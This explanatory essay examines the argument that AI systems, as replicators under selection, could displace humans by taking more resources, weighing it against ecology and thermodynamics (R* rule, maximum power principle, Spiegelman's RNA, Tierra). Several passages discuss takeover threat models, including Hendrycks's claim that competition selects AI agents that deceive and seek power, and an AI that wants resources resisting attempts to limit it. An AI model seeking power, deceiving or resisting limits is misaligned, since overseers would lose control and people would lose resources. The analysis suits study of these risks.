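# Do resource-hungry replicators win, and would AI systems outcompete humans?

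## The argument and the evolutionary ideas behind it

An old argument in evolutionary theory holds that replicators that turn more matter and energy into copies of themselves eventually crowd out those that turn less. Several writers have applied this argument to artificial intelligence. People can copy an AI system about as easily as any other file, and a capable enough system might copy itself. AI systems also run on electricity, land, metals and money, which humans also use. If the systems that spread fastest are the ones that take the most, AI systems will end up with most of these resources and humans with little or nothing, regardless of what AI developers intended.

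Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), published four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Although he ended the essay by calling for the destruction of every machine, he also supposed that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on people. Lo and Zhao (2026) turn this conjecture into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In the model, dependence on humans favours helpful AI systems only under certain conditions, and the human population can fall to zero where AI systems can grow without human help.

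### Replicators, selection and fitness

A replicator is anything that leaves copies which share its features. Richard Dawkins, who popularized the word in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), defined it as "any entity in the universe of which copies are made", and the essay *Darwin's LLMs* applies that definition to AI models. Genes, computer files and jokes all fit the definition. A replicator does not have to copy itself. Viruses rely on the machinery of the cells they infect, and *Darwin's LLMs* uses this example to answer the objection that AI models cannot evolve while they depend on human developers and hardware.

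Copying alone does not produce evolution. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's theory down to three principles, which he and others have since reworded several times. In the form that most authors now use, they are:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble other members of the population.
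3. Differential reproduction: members with different versions of the trait leave offspring at different rates.

Lewontin later described the three conditions as both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection, in a passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Philosophers have since found borderline cases that don't fit neatly, but the conditions are still the usual test for whether selection can act on something new.

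The conditions on the list don't require genes, cells or life. Lewontin stressed that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, as long as parents and offspring correlate. The conditions don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster.

The members of the population also don't have to want anything. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a population made entirely of software, in which AI agents compete in a simulated market. Each agent has its own prompt, the written instructions that govern its behaviour. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program replaces it with a new one, whose prompt is an altered copy of a prompt picked at random from the five most profitable agents. The agents have no opportunity to strategise against one another, yet the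 prompts vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates.

The three conditions can also be met whether or not a person does the choosing. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant within biology. The distinction matters more in practice for AI systems. Under human-controlled selection, people decide which systems to copy and by what standard, whereas under uncontrolled selection the systems copy themselves and no person sets the standard.

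The third condition depends on fitness, which here means the rate at which a type leaves copies in a given environment, not its strength, intelligence or worth. A thought experiment from Godfrey-Smith shows why fitness must be a rate rather than a count of offspring. Every individual in a population splits into two, but type A splits after one day and type B after two. Each individual leaves two offspring, so the types are equal by that count. Yet A multiplies by 2 each day and B by the square root of 2, about 1.41. If the population starts with one of each, after ten days there are 1,024 A's and 32 B's.

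Which types spread depends just as much on the environment. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, and some of them spread. One resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, this mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. The mutant was therefore much fitter, but only when the chemical was present. The chemical is an example of a selection pressure, meaning any feature of the environment that makes some heritable types leave more copies than others.

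### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose two types grow exponentially at rates r₁ and r₂, and neither affects the other. Type 1 then has N₁(0)·exp(r₁t) members at time t, and type 2 has N₂(0)·exp(r₂t). Divide one by the other:

N₁(t) / N₂(t) = [N₁(0) / N₂(0)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)t)

How the ratio changes depends only on the difference between the two growth rates, which biologists call the selection coefficient. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses it to predict, from the separate growth rates of two lines of cancer cells, how fast one will gain on the other. The formula does not require the two populations to be related, so the argument can cover humans and AI systems as well as rival strains of one bacterium.

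Now take a fast type that grows 12% a period and a slow type that grows 10%, and let the fast type start as 1 individual in 1,000. Each period the ratio of fast to slow rises by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.018. To reach half the population, the fast type has to bring that ratio from 1:999 up to 1:1, which takes ln(999)/ln(1.12/1.10), or about 383 periods. (The exponential formula needs continuous rates, which are the logarithms of 1.12 and 1.10 and differ by 0.0180. Putting in 0.02 gives 345 periods, somewhat too few.)

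| Period | Fast type's share | Slow type's numbers, no resource limit | Slow type's numbers, total held at 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 999 | 999 |
| 128 | 1% | about 200 million | 990 |
| 383 | 50% | about 7 × 10¹⁸ | 501 |
| 638 | 99% | about 3 × 10²⁹ | 10 |
| 767 | 99.9% | about 6 × 10³⁴ | 1 |

At period 128, 99% of individuals are still of the slow type, and someone who took a census then might conclude that little was happening. With the same 2-point advantage, the fast type then grows from 1% to 50% of the population in another 255 periods, and from 50% to 99% in 255 more. Doubling the difference in continuous growth rates would halve all of these times. But the fast type gains share only while the gap lasts. If the slow type's growth rate catches up at period 200, the shares stop changing.

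The third column shows that the slow type keeps growing by 10% every period. By the time it loses its majority, it is about seven million billion times as numerous as at the start. Its share of the population falls, which is relative displacement. If humans were the slow type and AI systems the fast one, relative displacement on its own would be compatible with every generation having more people, each of them richer.

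### What a resource limit changes

No real environment has room for 10³⁴ individuals. The simplest way to add a limit is to assume food for exactly 1,000. Each period, both types breed at their usual rates, and individuals then starve at random until 1,000 are left. The shares follow the same course as before, because random deaths do not favour either type. But average growth is now zero, and the slow type always grows more slowly than the average, so its numbers must fall. If p is the fast type's share, the slow type shrinks at the rate p(r₁ − r₂). This rate is close to zero at first and is 0.9% a period around period 383. By period 767, one individual of the slow type remains, as the last column of the table shows.

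This is absolute displacement, in which a type's numbers or resources fall, in the extreme case to zero. Growth rates differ by the same amount in both columns, so the change in outcome is due entirely to the limit.

A limit that slows growth gradually has the same effect, by a route that is easier to recognise in nature. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* sets out a standard pair of equations in which each type's growth slows as the numbers of either type rise. If every individual, of either type, slows everyone's growth by the same amount, then in the example above an environment that could support 1,000 of the slow type alone could support about 1,190 of the fast type alone. Both types grow while there is room, but the fast type keeps growing after the total passes 1,000, when the slow type can only decline. *On measuring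 selection in experimental evolution* makes the general point that if crowding leaves the fast type's advantage unchanged, the environment must also be able to support that type in larger numbers.

The assumption that all individuals hamper each other equally, whatever their type, is a strong one. If members of each type mostly hamper others of the same type, as animals with different diets do, both types can persist.

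Another way to describe the limit is by how much each competitor eats. *The role of the ecological scaffold* models two kinds of microbe that share a fixed supply of nutrient, one of which eats more slowly. If the slower kind eats at half the speed of the other, it gets a third of the supply when their numbers are equal, and only about a twentieth when it is down to a tenth of the population. The microbes eat all the nutrient and turn it into new cells, so whatever one kind eats is unavailable to the other.

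Biologists sometimes confuse a type's share of a population with its numbers. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* traces one long-running confusion to the word "common", which can refer to either. The distinction matters a great deal for the argument about AI. Lewontin's example of bacteria in surplus broth shows that selection can happen without scarcity, but one type reduces another's numbers only if resources are scarce or it harms the other directly. So even a complete proof that AI systems evolve by natural selection would not show that humans lose anything they have.

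### The argument in five premises

The full argument has five premises:

1. Types that copy faster come to dominate.
2. Types that take in more matter and energy copy faster.
3. AI systems are, or will become, a population under selection.
4. AI systems need the resources that humans need, and can take more of them.
5. Nothing stops the process in time.

Conclusion: AI systems displace humans.

Premise 1 is arithmetic about the two growth rates, and it holds if the gap between them lasts. Premise 2 is an empirical claim. Bettencourt gives the reasoning behind it in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*: every organism must harvest energy to live, so organisms that harvest more can sustain larger numbers of their kind. This is plausible as a tendency, but a type can also become more common for reasons unrelated to intake, as Spiegelman's mutant RNA did by resisting a poison.

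The first three premises concern only AI systems. They imply that resource-hungry kinds will become common among AI systems, much as the profitable prompts did in the simulated market. Premise 4 introduces humans and the shared limit that absolute displacement requires. Someone could accept all of the evolutionary theory and still reject the conclusion by rejecting premise 4, for instance if they thought AI systems would draw mainly on energy and materials that people would never have used.

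Premise 5 has to rule out many possible interruptions. People might change their criteria for choosing which systems to copy, ration electricity and chips, or agree on rules that every developer must follow. The premise includes the words "in time" because a slow takeover leaves more time for such measures than a fast one. In the example, the 383 periods could be years or hours.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "displace" can mean reducing humans' share of resources or reducing the amount they hold. On the first reading, AI systems that control 99% of an economy's resources have displaced humans even if the amount humans hold keeps growing. Most people who find the argument alarming have the second reading in mind, in which human holdings shrink towards nothing.

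### The further claim that AI systems will want resources

Many presentations of the argument add that selection will give AI systems a desire for resources, or for power as a means to them. None of the five premises includes this claim about minds. A fast-growing strain of bacteria takes over a flask without wanting to, and *Darwin's LLMs* says that traits that cause more copying of AI models likewise become more common with or without a motive. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whatever the system intends. His example is an AI system that automates a task and leaves a person without a job.

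The claim could also be true for reasons other than selection among AI systems. Developers might train a system to pursue a goal that more resources would help it reach.

Critics of the evolutionary argument have often disputed this added claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) grants that natural selection gave animals a drive to acquire resources and keep rivals away from them, because their ancestors had to compete for them. It argues that AI systems are selected for being useful, and that nothing in that process would give them a desire to dominate. The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes a more conditional view in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay for the magazine Quillette. He argues that selection does not by itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that whether they become so depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

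The objections, if correct, rule out one frightening scenario, in which a machine plots to seize what people own, but they weaken the five premises less. Even if people copy AI systems only because the systems are useful, and no system ever wants anything, the data centres still use power and land. If useful systems earn enough to outbid households for both, human holdings can shrink.

Desire does matter for premise 5, however, because a system that wants resources may plan ahead and resist attempts to limit it, which the bacteria in the flask cannot do.

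### Who has made the argument, and in what spirit

Writers on this argument stress different premises and view the outcome differently. In 1922 the biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* that the struggle for existence favours the organisms best at capturing available energy and directing it towards preserving their species. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, warned that unchecked evolution among digital minds, which could copy themselves almost instantly, might eliminate everything people value even as intelligence and complexity increased, though he did not claim that it would. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries will select for AI agents that deceive, gain power and care little for humans. The effective accelerationists, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, hold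 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that thermodynamics favours whatever captures more free energy, and they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends.

Lotka wrote about organisms in general and drew no moral, beyond suggesting that humans, by speeding up the circulation of matter through living things, had perhaps been fulfilling a law of nature without knowing it. The effective accelerationists welcome the prospect of minds that are no longer biological and want to hasten it. Szathmáry sees it as a danger to prevent. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he says that evolving AI may "replace or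 at least dominate humans" if people fail to act. Hendrycks names the AI scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton among those who see a takeover by AI systems as natural or even desirable. He objects that such thinkers seem to confuse evolution with progress.

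## Whether the replicator that takes the most resources wins

Premise 2 of the argument is that types which take in more matter and energy copy faster. But a type's growth rate also depends on how many copies it makes from each unit it takes in, and on how quickly it loses members:

growth rate = intake × copies per unit of intake − loss rate

Suppose each organism in a population eats 10 units of food a day and makes 0.05 copies of itself from each unit, and the population loses a tenth of its members each day. The population grows at a rate of 0.4 a day. If each organism ate twice as much and nothing else changed, the rate would rise to 0.9. If eating twice as much also cut the copies made from each unit to 0.02, the rate would fall to 0.3. So premise 2 is true if the copies per unit and the loss rate don't change, and most of the biological evidence is about whether they stay fixed when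 intake rises.

### Lotka's claim and its qualifier

The idea behind premise 2 goes back to Lotka's 1922 paper, which Bettencourt reads as equating fitness with the ability to obtain energy. Lotka's own claim was more guarded. He reasoned that if several species compete for energy that living things already use, selection at first only changes which of them gets it. The total flow rises when a species appears that can tap an unused source, and it can also rise when living matter turns over faster. His example of faster turnover was American agriculture, which then produced about 137 trillion kilocalories of food a year, enough for 105 million people. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and harvest two a year instead of one, the same fields would feed twice as many people without holding more plants at any one time.

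Lotka concluded from these cases that natural selection tends to maximise the energy flowing through living things as a whole, "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject". He pointed out that selection can only work on types that arise, and he thought it probable, but not certain, that types able to raise the flow would. He also admitted that he had not yet established what the phrase about constraints meant.

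Lotka partly answers this in his closing paragraph. When the supply of energy is limited, he argues, the most economical organism has the advantage. If the supply can grow, economy still helps, but two equally economical species will eventually compete, and the one better at tapping unused sources will win. He therefore expected the species that takes more energy to win when some was still unused and its rivals were no more economical.

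Some later writers proposed Lotka's principle as a fourth law of thermodynamics. In *What did Lotka really say?*, Sciubba (2011) reviewed the original papers and doubted that the principle applies so generally. He also found that Lotka consistently wrote about available energy, meaning energy that can do work, and the best use of it. This matters for premise 2 because an organism can take in a lot of energy but lose most of it as heat, which doesn't increase its numbers.

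Van Valen, in *Energy and Evolution*, instead proposed a law that natural selection maximises "expansive energy", the energy that goes into growth and reproduction. This is easier to defend than premise 2 but much closer to a definition, because energy spent on reproduction is nearly the same thing as copying. An organism with a small intake can also spend a large part of it on reproduction.

Even supporters of the principle allow exceptions. Tyler, in *More to life than power?*, imagines a planet with two kinds of microscopic plant, one with more efficient chlorophyll and one that can build taller structures. The taller kind may win by shading its rival, although it is worse at using light. Tyler expects a plant with both abilities to eventually appear and take over, so he treats the principle as a long-term statistical tendency. This argument works if one plant can have both abilities at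 full strength. But if a tall stem uses material the plant needs for chlorophyll, no such plant will arise, and the winner will depend on which ability matters more in that environment.

### Why the greatest power comes at middling efficiency

In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton argued that physics imposes this kind of trade-off between speed and efficiency. Odum had wondered why photosynthesis is so inefficient. According to Hall and McWhirter's *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (2023), he and Pinkerton concluded that competition favours the efficiency that yields the most useful energy per unit of time, which is lower than the maximum possible. Odum later called this the maximum power principle.

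They illustrated this with Atwood's machine, a rope over a pulley with a basket on each end. A falling rock in one basket lifts a load of coal in the other. If the coal weighs almost nothing, it rises quickly, but the trip delivers hardly any coal and most of the rock's energy turns into heat when the rock hits the ground. If the coal weighs nearly as much as the rock, the trip wastes very little energy but takes a very long time.

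Let x be the weight of the coal divided by the weight of the rock. Both travel the same distance, so x is also the efficiency, the share of the rock's energy that ends up in the lifted coal. Without friction, the acceleration is proportional to (1 − x)/(1 + x), and the time for a trip that starts from rest is proportional to one over the square root of the acceleration. Useful power is the energy delivered divided by the time taken:

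power ∝ x · √[(1 − x)/(1 + x)]

The power is zero at x = 0, where there is no load, and at x = 1, where nothing moves. Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + x = 1, so the peak is at x = 0.618. Odum and Pinkerton put it at 50%, but Glazier (2024) cites 61.8% as the correct figure in *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems*. The peak would be at exactly 50% if speed were proportional to the difference between the weights, because power would then be proportional to x(1 − x). The correction makes little practical difference, since the machine delivers 96% of its maximum power at 50% efficiency.

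If organisms work the same way, one that extracts all the energy from its food will be too slow, and one that extracts it too quickly will waste too much. Hall and McWhirter add that the best efficiency is higher when energy or raw materials are scarce and lower when they are plentiful, which agrees with Lotka's closing paragraph.

Glazier's review of living systems casts doubt on whether the trade-off between power and efficiency is a general rule. He found that the two rise together at least as often as one rises while the other falls. Many microbes and farm animals grow more efficiently when they grow faster, largely because maintenance takes a smaller share of a larger intake. An animal that needs 10 units of food a day for maintenance has half its food left for growth if it eats 20 units, and three quarters if it eats 40. Glazier hypothesizes that trade-offs are common in how organisms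 take up resources, but that speed and efficiency usually rise together in how they use what they have absorbed. Where he is right about use, premise 2 has some support, because a larger intake then also produces more copies per unit of resource.

Few studies have tested the maximum power principle directly. Hall and McWhirter acknowledge that Odum never really tested it and sometimes said a direct test might be impossible. In one later attempt, Nancy Harris, Charles Hall and Ariel Lugo measured photosynthesis and respiration at different elevations in the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico. Net production peaked at an intermediate elevation, as they expected. But they were comparing stretches of forest on different parts of a mountain, so their result doesn't show that a more powerful tree displaces a less powerful neighbor.

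Chapman, Childers and Vallino (2016), in *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology*, searched the ecological literature and reviewed 11 studies that applied or tested the principle, many of them with computer models. None of the studies that cited Odum and Pinkerton measured power as a function of efficiency, the relationship the theory is about. One of the 11, by John DeLong (2008), bears directly on premise 2. DeLong concluded that the principle predicts the results of laboratory competitions between two species. Ecologists already had another rule for experiments of this kind, and it had been tested far more.

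### Competition for one scarce resource

The ecologist David Tilman developed the R* rule (pronounced "R star"). When several types compete for a single limiting resource, the winner is the type that can persist at the lowest level of that resource.

The rule follows from a simple model. Let R be the level of the resource, for instance the concentration of a nutrient in a lake. Each type copies at the rate aR/(K + R). Here a is its top rate, which it approaches when the resource is plentiful, and K is the level at which it reaches half its top rate, so a type with a low K does well on little. Members die or wash away at the rate m. While copying outpaces loss, the population grows and eats the resource down. It stops growing when the two rates are equal:

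aR/(K + R) = m

Multiplying out gives aR = mK + mR, and solving for R gives the level at which the type just holds steady:

R* = mK/(a − m)

A second type with a lower R* can still grow at the resource level where the first type only holds steady. As it grows, it pushes the resource down further, until the first type dies faster than it copies itself.

Suppose a fast type has a = 1 and K = 1, and a thrifty type has a = 0.5 and K = 0.1. Which of them wins depends on the loss rate:

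| Loss rate m | R* of the fast type | R* of the thrifty type | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.025 | Thrifty |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.15 | Thrifty |
| 0.444 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Fast |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | Cannot persist | Fast |

When losses are heavy, a type must copy itself quickly to maintain its numbers. This requires a high level of the resource, at which maximum copying speed matters more than the ability to live on little. When losses are light, the types keep competing until the resource is nearly gone.

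An observer who saw only the start could easily pick the wrong winner. At a resource level of 10, the fast type copies at a rate of 0.91 and the thrifty type at 0.50, so the fast type pulls ahead at first whatever the loss rate. With a loss rate of 0.1, the fast type later loses because once the thrifty type has brought the resource down to 0.025, the fast type's numbers shrink by about 7% per unit of time.

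The example refutes premise 2 if "takes in more" means having the larger appetite when food is plentiful. A defender could reply that it should mean having the larger appetite when food is scarce. At a resource level of 0.1, the thrifty type copies at a rate of 0.25 and the fast type at 0.09. If both use the same amount of food per copy, the thrifty type eats nearly three times as much.

The thrifty type also leaves less of the resource behind. Suppose fresh water flows in with the resource at level 1, and the outflow removes both resource and organisms at a rate of 0.1. The thrifty type uses 97.5% of the supply, whereas the fast type on its own would have used 89%. The thrifty type wins by starving its rival, so thrift here does not mean restraint. In the simplest setting, the type that survives on the lowest level of the resource also consumes the most of the supply, which may also explain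 how the maximum power principle and the R* rule can both predict the winners of laboratory competitions.

Experiments strongly support the R* rule, though mostly in small organisms. An earlier review counted eight experimental papers for the rule and five against. Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman (2007), in _Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?_, reexamined the same 13 papers and found that 12 supported the rule, while the conditions in the other did not allow a proper test. They limited their conclusion to bacteria and plankton.

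One example is an experiment on two freshwater algae, *Asterionella* and *Synedra*, which both need silicate. Measurements of how each grew on silicate at various temperatures implied that *Asterionella* should win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports that they did. At 20°C the two had similar silicate requirements, so the measurements did not predict a clear winner, but *Synedra* won from every starting mixture.

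The formula also has no term for how much nutrient flows in, so it predicts that the loss rate at which the winner changes does not depend on the supply. But Miyazaki, Takeya and colleagues, in *Effects of Ammonium Concentration and Dilution on the Competition*, grew a cyanobacterium with a green alga and found that this loss rate changed with the supply.

Larger organisms raise a different problem because they can divide their resources in different ways. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in _The R* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem_, modelled trees that divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood while competing for light and nutrients. Putting as much energy as possible into roots gave the lowest R*, and a different division gave the highest energy intake, but the winning trees used neither strategy. When trees compete for two resources, the tree that is best at capturing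 one resource can lose to a tree that is reasonably good at capturing both.

### Speed against yield

The formula for R* does not include how much food a copy uses up. If each copy of the fast type used up twice as much food, and the type ate twice as fast to make up for it, every number in the table would stay the same. The only difference would be that the environment would end up supporting half as many of the fast type. So when all types eat from the same pool, a type gains nothing merely by needing less food per copy, because its rivals can eat whatever it saves.

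Cells face this problem when they break down sugar to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their activities. *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* (Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer, 2001) described it as an evolutionary dilemma. A cell can make ATP quickly and get little from each molecule of sugar, or make it slowly and get more. Fast cells may have the advantage over slow ones when they share the sugar, even though a population of only slow cells would make more ATP from it.

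The physical reason is much the same as for the pulley. According to *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, a cell that stores more of the sugar's energy as ATP has less left to drive the reactions forward, so they run more slowly. Many bacteria and yeasts, and some mammalian cells, use the faster reactions even with plenty of oxygen, and excrete acetate, lactate or alcohol that they could have burned for more ATP. A popular method of modelling metabolism finds the reactions that would give the highest yield, but *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* notes that living cells often use different ones. Fast-growing yeast, for example, turns part of its glucose into alcohol instead of respiring all of it.

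Frugal cells can win if each has its own supply. A wasteful strain might double every hour, while a frugal strain doubles every 1.2 hours but produces 50% more cells from the same amount of sugar. If they share a flask in which the sugar lasts ten hours, the wasteful strain multiplies by 1,024 and the frugal one by about 320. The ratio of wasteful to frugal cells more than triples, and the frugal strain gains nothing from its better yield.

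If each founding cell instead has a separate droplet with its own sugar, and enough time to use it all, speed no longer matters. Each frugal founder then leaves 1.5 times as many descendants as each wasteful one. If someone pools the cells, puts them singly into new droplets and repeats the procedure, a frugal strain that starts as 1 cell in 1,000 makes up half the population after about 17 rounds.

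In 2013, Herwig Bachmann and colleagues ran an experiment with two strains of *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used in making cheese. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* describes the strains. The ordinary strain, given plenty of glucose, turns it into lactate and gains 2 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose. The other strain lacks an enzyme for making lactate, so it uses a slower route that yields 3 molecules of ATP. When the researchers enclosed the bacteria in droplets and transferred them repeatedly, the slower, more efficient strain became more common.

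This experiment began with a frugal strain already in the mixture, and evolving one may be harder. The *Escherichia coli* study also grew bacteria in droplets and obtained a mutant that produced more cells from its food. But the mutant released as much acetate per unit of glucose as its ancestor, so selection had raised the yield in a way that the theory of wasteful metabolism would not suggest.

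Frugal types can sometimes survive without private supplies. Craig MacLean and Ivana Gudelj (2006) grew two strains of yeast in competition. The strains were genetically alike except that one used glucose quickly and wastefully, the other slowly and efficiently. They either coexisted or one excluded the other, depending on how conditions varied in space and time. Fast metabolism can have drawbacks, such as a build-up of toxic by-products, which may help the slower strain persist. According to Innovations Report's *Survival of the selfless*, the researchers suggested that the ideal organism would switch between the two kinds of metabolism as circumstances required.

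### Replicators that win by shrinking

In some experiments, selection for faster copying has made replicators smaller, so that each copy takes less material. The best known is another of Spiegelman's experiments with RNA, reported in 1967. He and his colleagues let an enzyme copy the RNA of a virus for a short time, moved a small sample into a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. Only molecules that copied quickly had many descendants in the sample. By the end, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and copied much faster.

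The lost stretches carried instructions for infecting bacteria and building new viruses, which were useless in a tube where the experimenters supplied everything. If the enzyme adds building blocks at a steady pace, it can make about six of the short molecules in the time it takes to make one original, while using building blocks at the same rate. The RNA improved the second term of the growth equation, copies per unit of intake, without needing a higher intake.

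Something similar happened in Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Tierra belongs to artificial life, the study of "life as it could be" (Stepney, *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, 2025). Ray started with a single 80-instruction program that copied itself into free computer memory. Copying errors produced variants, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted programs to make room.

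Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the section that does the copying, and they ran a neighbour's instead. They took less time to copy because they were short. They could not completely replace their hosts, because a parasite could not copy itself without a host nearby.

Which program sizes did well also depended on how Ray shared out processor time. If every program got the same amount, short programs had the advantage because they needed less time per copy. If Ray gave longer programs enough extra time, they had the advantage instead.

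### Mice, elephants and equal fitness

Species that consume very different amounts of resources also coexist for very long periods. An elephant eats thousands of times as much as a mouse, yet elephants have not crowded out mice. James Brown, Charles Hall and Richard Sibly (2018) explained this by arguing that species of all sizes have roughly equal fitness, if fitness means the energy that each gram of parent passes on to surviving offspring over a generation.

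They attribute this to speed and lifespan cancelling out. Each gram of a small animal makes new tissue faster than each gram of a large one, but small animals also live shorter lives. Lifespan rises with roughly the fourth root of body mass, and the speed at which each gram makes tissue falls by about the same factor. In an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another, each gram makes new tissue a tenth as fast, but a generation lasts ten times as long, so each gram makes about the same amount of tissue over a generation.

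The finding is evidence against a simple rule that bigger consumers replace smaller ones. It is weaker evidence against premise 2, which is about how fast types copy over time. Like Godfrey-Smith's type A, which splits faster, mice would outbreed elephants in an empty habitat with food for both, because their generations are shorter. The comparison also covers only species that have survived. Many of them, including mice and elephants, eat largely different foods, so it cannot show what happens when two species depend on the same scarce food.

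Glazier disputes the finding itself. He measures a species' fitness by the rate at which it produces new tissue, and he expects that rate to fall as body size rises, partly because the risk of death depends on size. On his view, small species are fitter than large ones, which does not support a version of premise 2 on which the individual with the largest total intake wins.

### Where a larger intake does win

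Premise 2 is most reliable while resources lie unclaimed. Every type can then copy at close to its top rate, so the ability to live on little gives almost no advantage. In the worked example, the fast type outgrows the thrifty one whenever the resource level is above 0.8. Chapman and colleagues suggest that the maximum power principle fits young ecosystems best for a similar reason. There is little living matter at first, so most of the energy goes into growth until nutrients or, less often, energy begin to run out. The fast type's advantage tends not to last, because its rapid growth uses up the unclaimed resource. It lasts longer if new sources keep turning up, particularly if the fast type is also the one that can use them.

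The fast type can keep its early advantage if floods, grazing or a strong current keep removing organisms, because the survivors never draw the resource down far enough to favour the thrifty type. In the example, the fast type keeps its advantage only if the loss rate is above 0.44, and at 0.5 the thrifty type cannot persist however much food there is. In a calmer environment with the same food, the thrifty type would have the advantage.

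Wasteful types also need open access to the food that others leave. *Lactococcus* lost that access when the researchers put it into droplets, but solid walls may not be necessary to block it. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that slow, high-yield metabolism can evolve where populations are spread out in space and do not mix freely. A frugal cell's neighbours are then mostly its relatives, so its relatives eat most of the sugar it leaves.

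## Macro-scale growth and micro-scale selection

The growth equation compares types that share an environment, such as two strains of bacteria in one flask. This is the micro scale, which covers differences in copying among individual organisms, programs or AI models. Some writers on AI argue instead from the macro scale, which covers totals for a whole system, such as the energy use of the biosphere or an economy, and selection among large units such as firms and states.

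A trend at one scale does not determine the trend at the other. Suppose bacteria use all 100 units of the energy that living things consume, and the total then doubles to 200. Bacteria may still use their 100 units while animals use the new 100, or animals may now use all 200. Selection within a population also does not always raise the total, since a wasteful strain can take over a shared flask and leave fewer cells in it.

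### Growing energy use and surviving bacteria

Over the long run, living things have come to use more sources of energy. In a 2017 paper whose abstract appears in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Olivia Judson divides the history of life into five epochs, each named after the energy source it added: geochemical energy, sunlight, oxygen, flesh and fire. The last three sources resulted from evolution. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* claims that organisms dissipated much more energy after the major transitions in the history of life.

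The older ways of living continued alongside the new ones. Judson notes that no category of energy source has disappeared, so the range has widened and ecosystems have become more diverse. According to *Bioenergetics evolution*, the first three sources still support almost all kinds of microbe alive today. The Scientific American opinion essay *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* adds that some single-celled organisms live much as they did before animals and plants evolved, while others have moved into new places such as animals' guts.

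This history counts against treating evolution as a contest over a fixed stock of resources. According to an abstract reposted by Bownds (2025), models based on power, the energy that organisms acquire and spend per unit of time, fit the history of adaptation better than zero-sum models, in which one organism's gain is another's loss. But this history gives only limited reassurance about any particular species. Humans are a single species, whereas bacteria are a vast group with members in almost every habitat. Many of the large animals that appeared in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, left no descendants, even though animals as a group flourished.

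Economies show a similar rise. Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, notes that human societies have always ended up using more energy overall, even as they used it more efficiently. He leaves open whether a general physical principle explains this. Old technologies have also sometimes survived this growth. *Machine Evolution*, an essay on how far biology can explain technological change, points out that people made hand axes with little change for over a million years, and that sewing needles from 60,000 years ago resemble modern ones.

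### Dissipative adaptation

The principle Buchanan had in mind is what the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation. England proposed that when an outside source of energy keeps pushing on matter, the matter tends to end up in arrangements with a history of absorbing a lot of that energy and releasing it as heat. Perunov, Marsland and England derive a version of this in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) for particles in surroundings at a constant temperature, driven by an outside force that varies over time.

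They start from a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares a sequence of events with the same sequence run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat the particles release on the forward path, and kT is roughly the energy of one random thermal jolt. If the forward path releases 10 kT of heat, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse.

The next step is to compare two different outcomes, A and B, that could follow from the same starting point. Writing Crooks's relation for each and dividing one by the other gives, after some approximations, a sum of three differences between A and B:

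ln(P_A / P_B) = difference in disorder + difference in ease of return + difference in reliable heat release

Disorder measures how many microscopic arrangements count as the same outcome, and outcomes with more arrangements are more likely. Ease of return matters because low barriers between two states make transitions easier in both directions. The third term is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, in units of kT, minus a correction for how much that heat varies between occasions.

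If A and B are equal in the first two terms, the outcome that releases more heat more reliably is more likely. A 5-unit advantage in the third term makes A about 148 times as likely as B. But the first two terms can outweigh the third. If A keeps that advantage but is so orderly and so hard to reach that the first two terms put it 8 units behind, it is only about a twentieth as likely as B.

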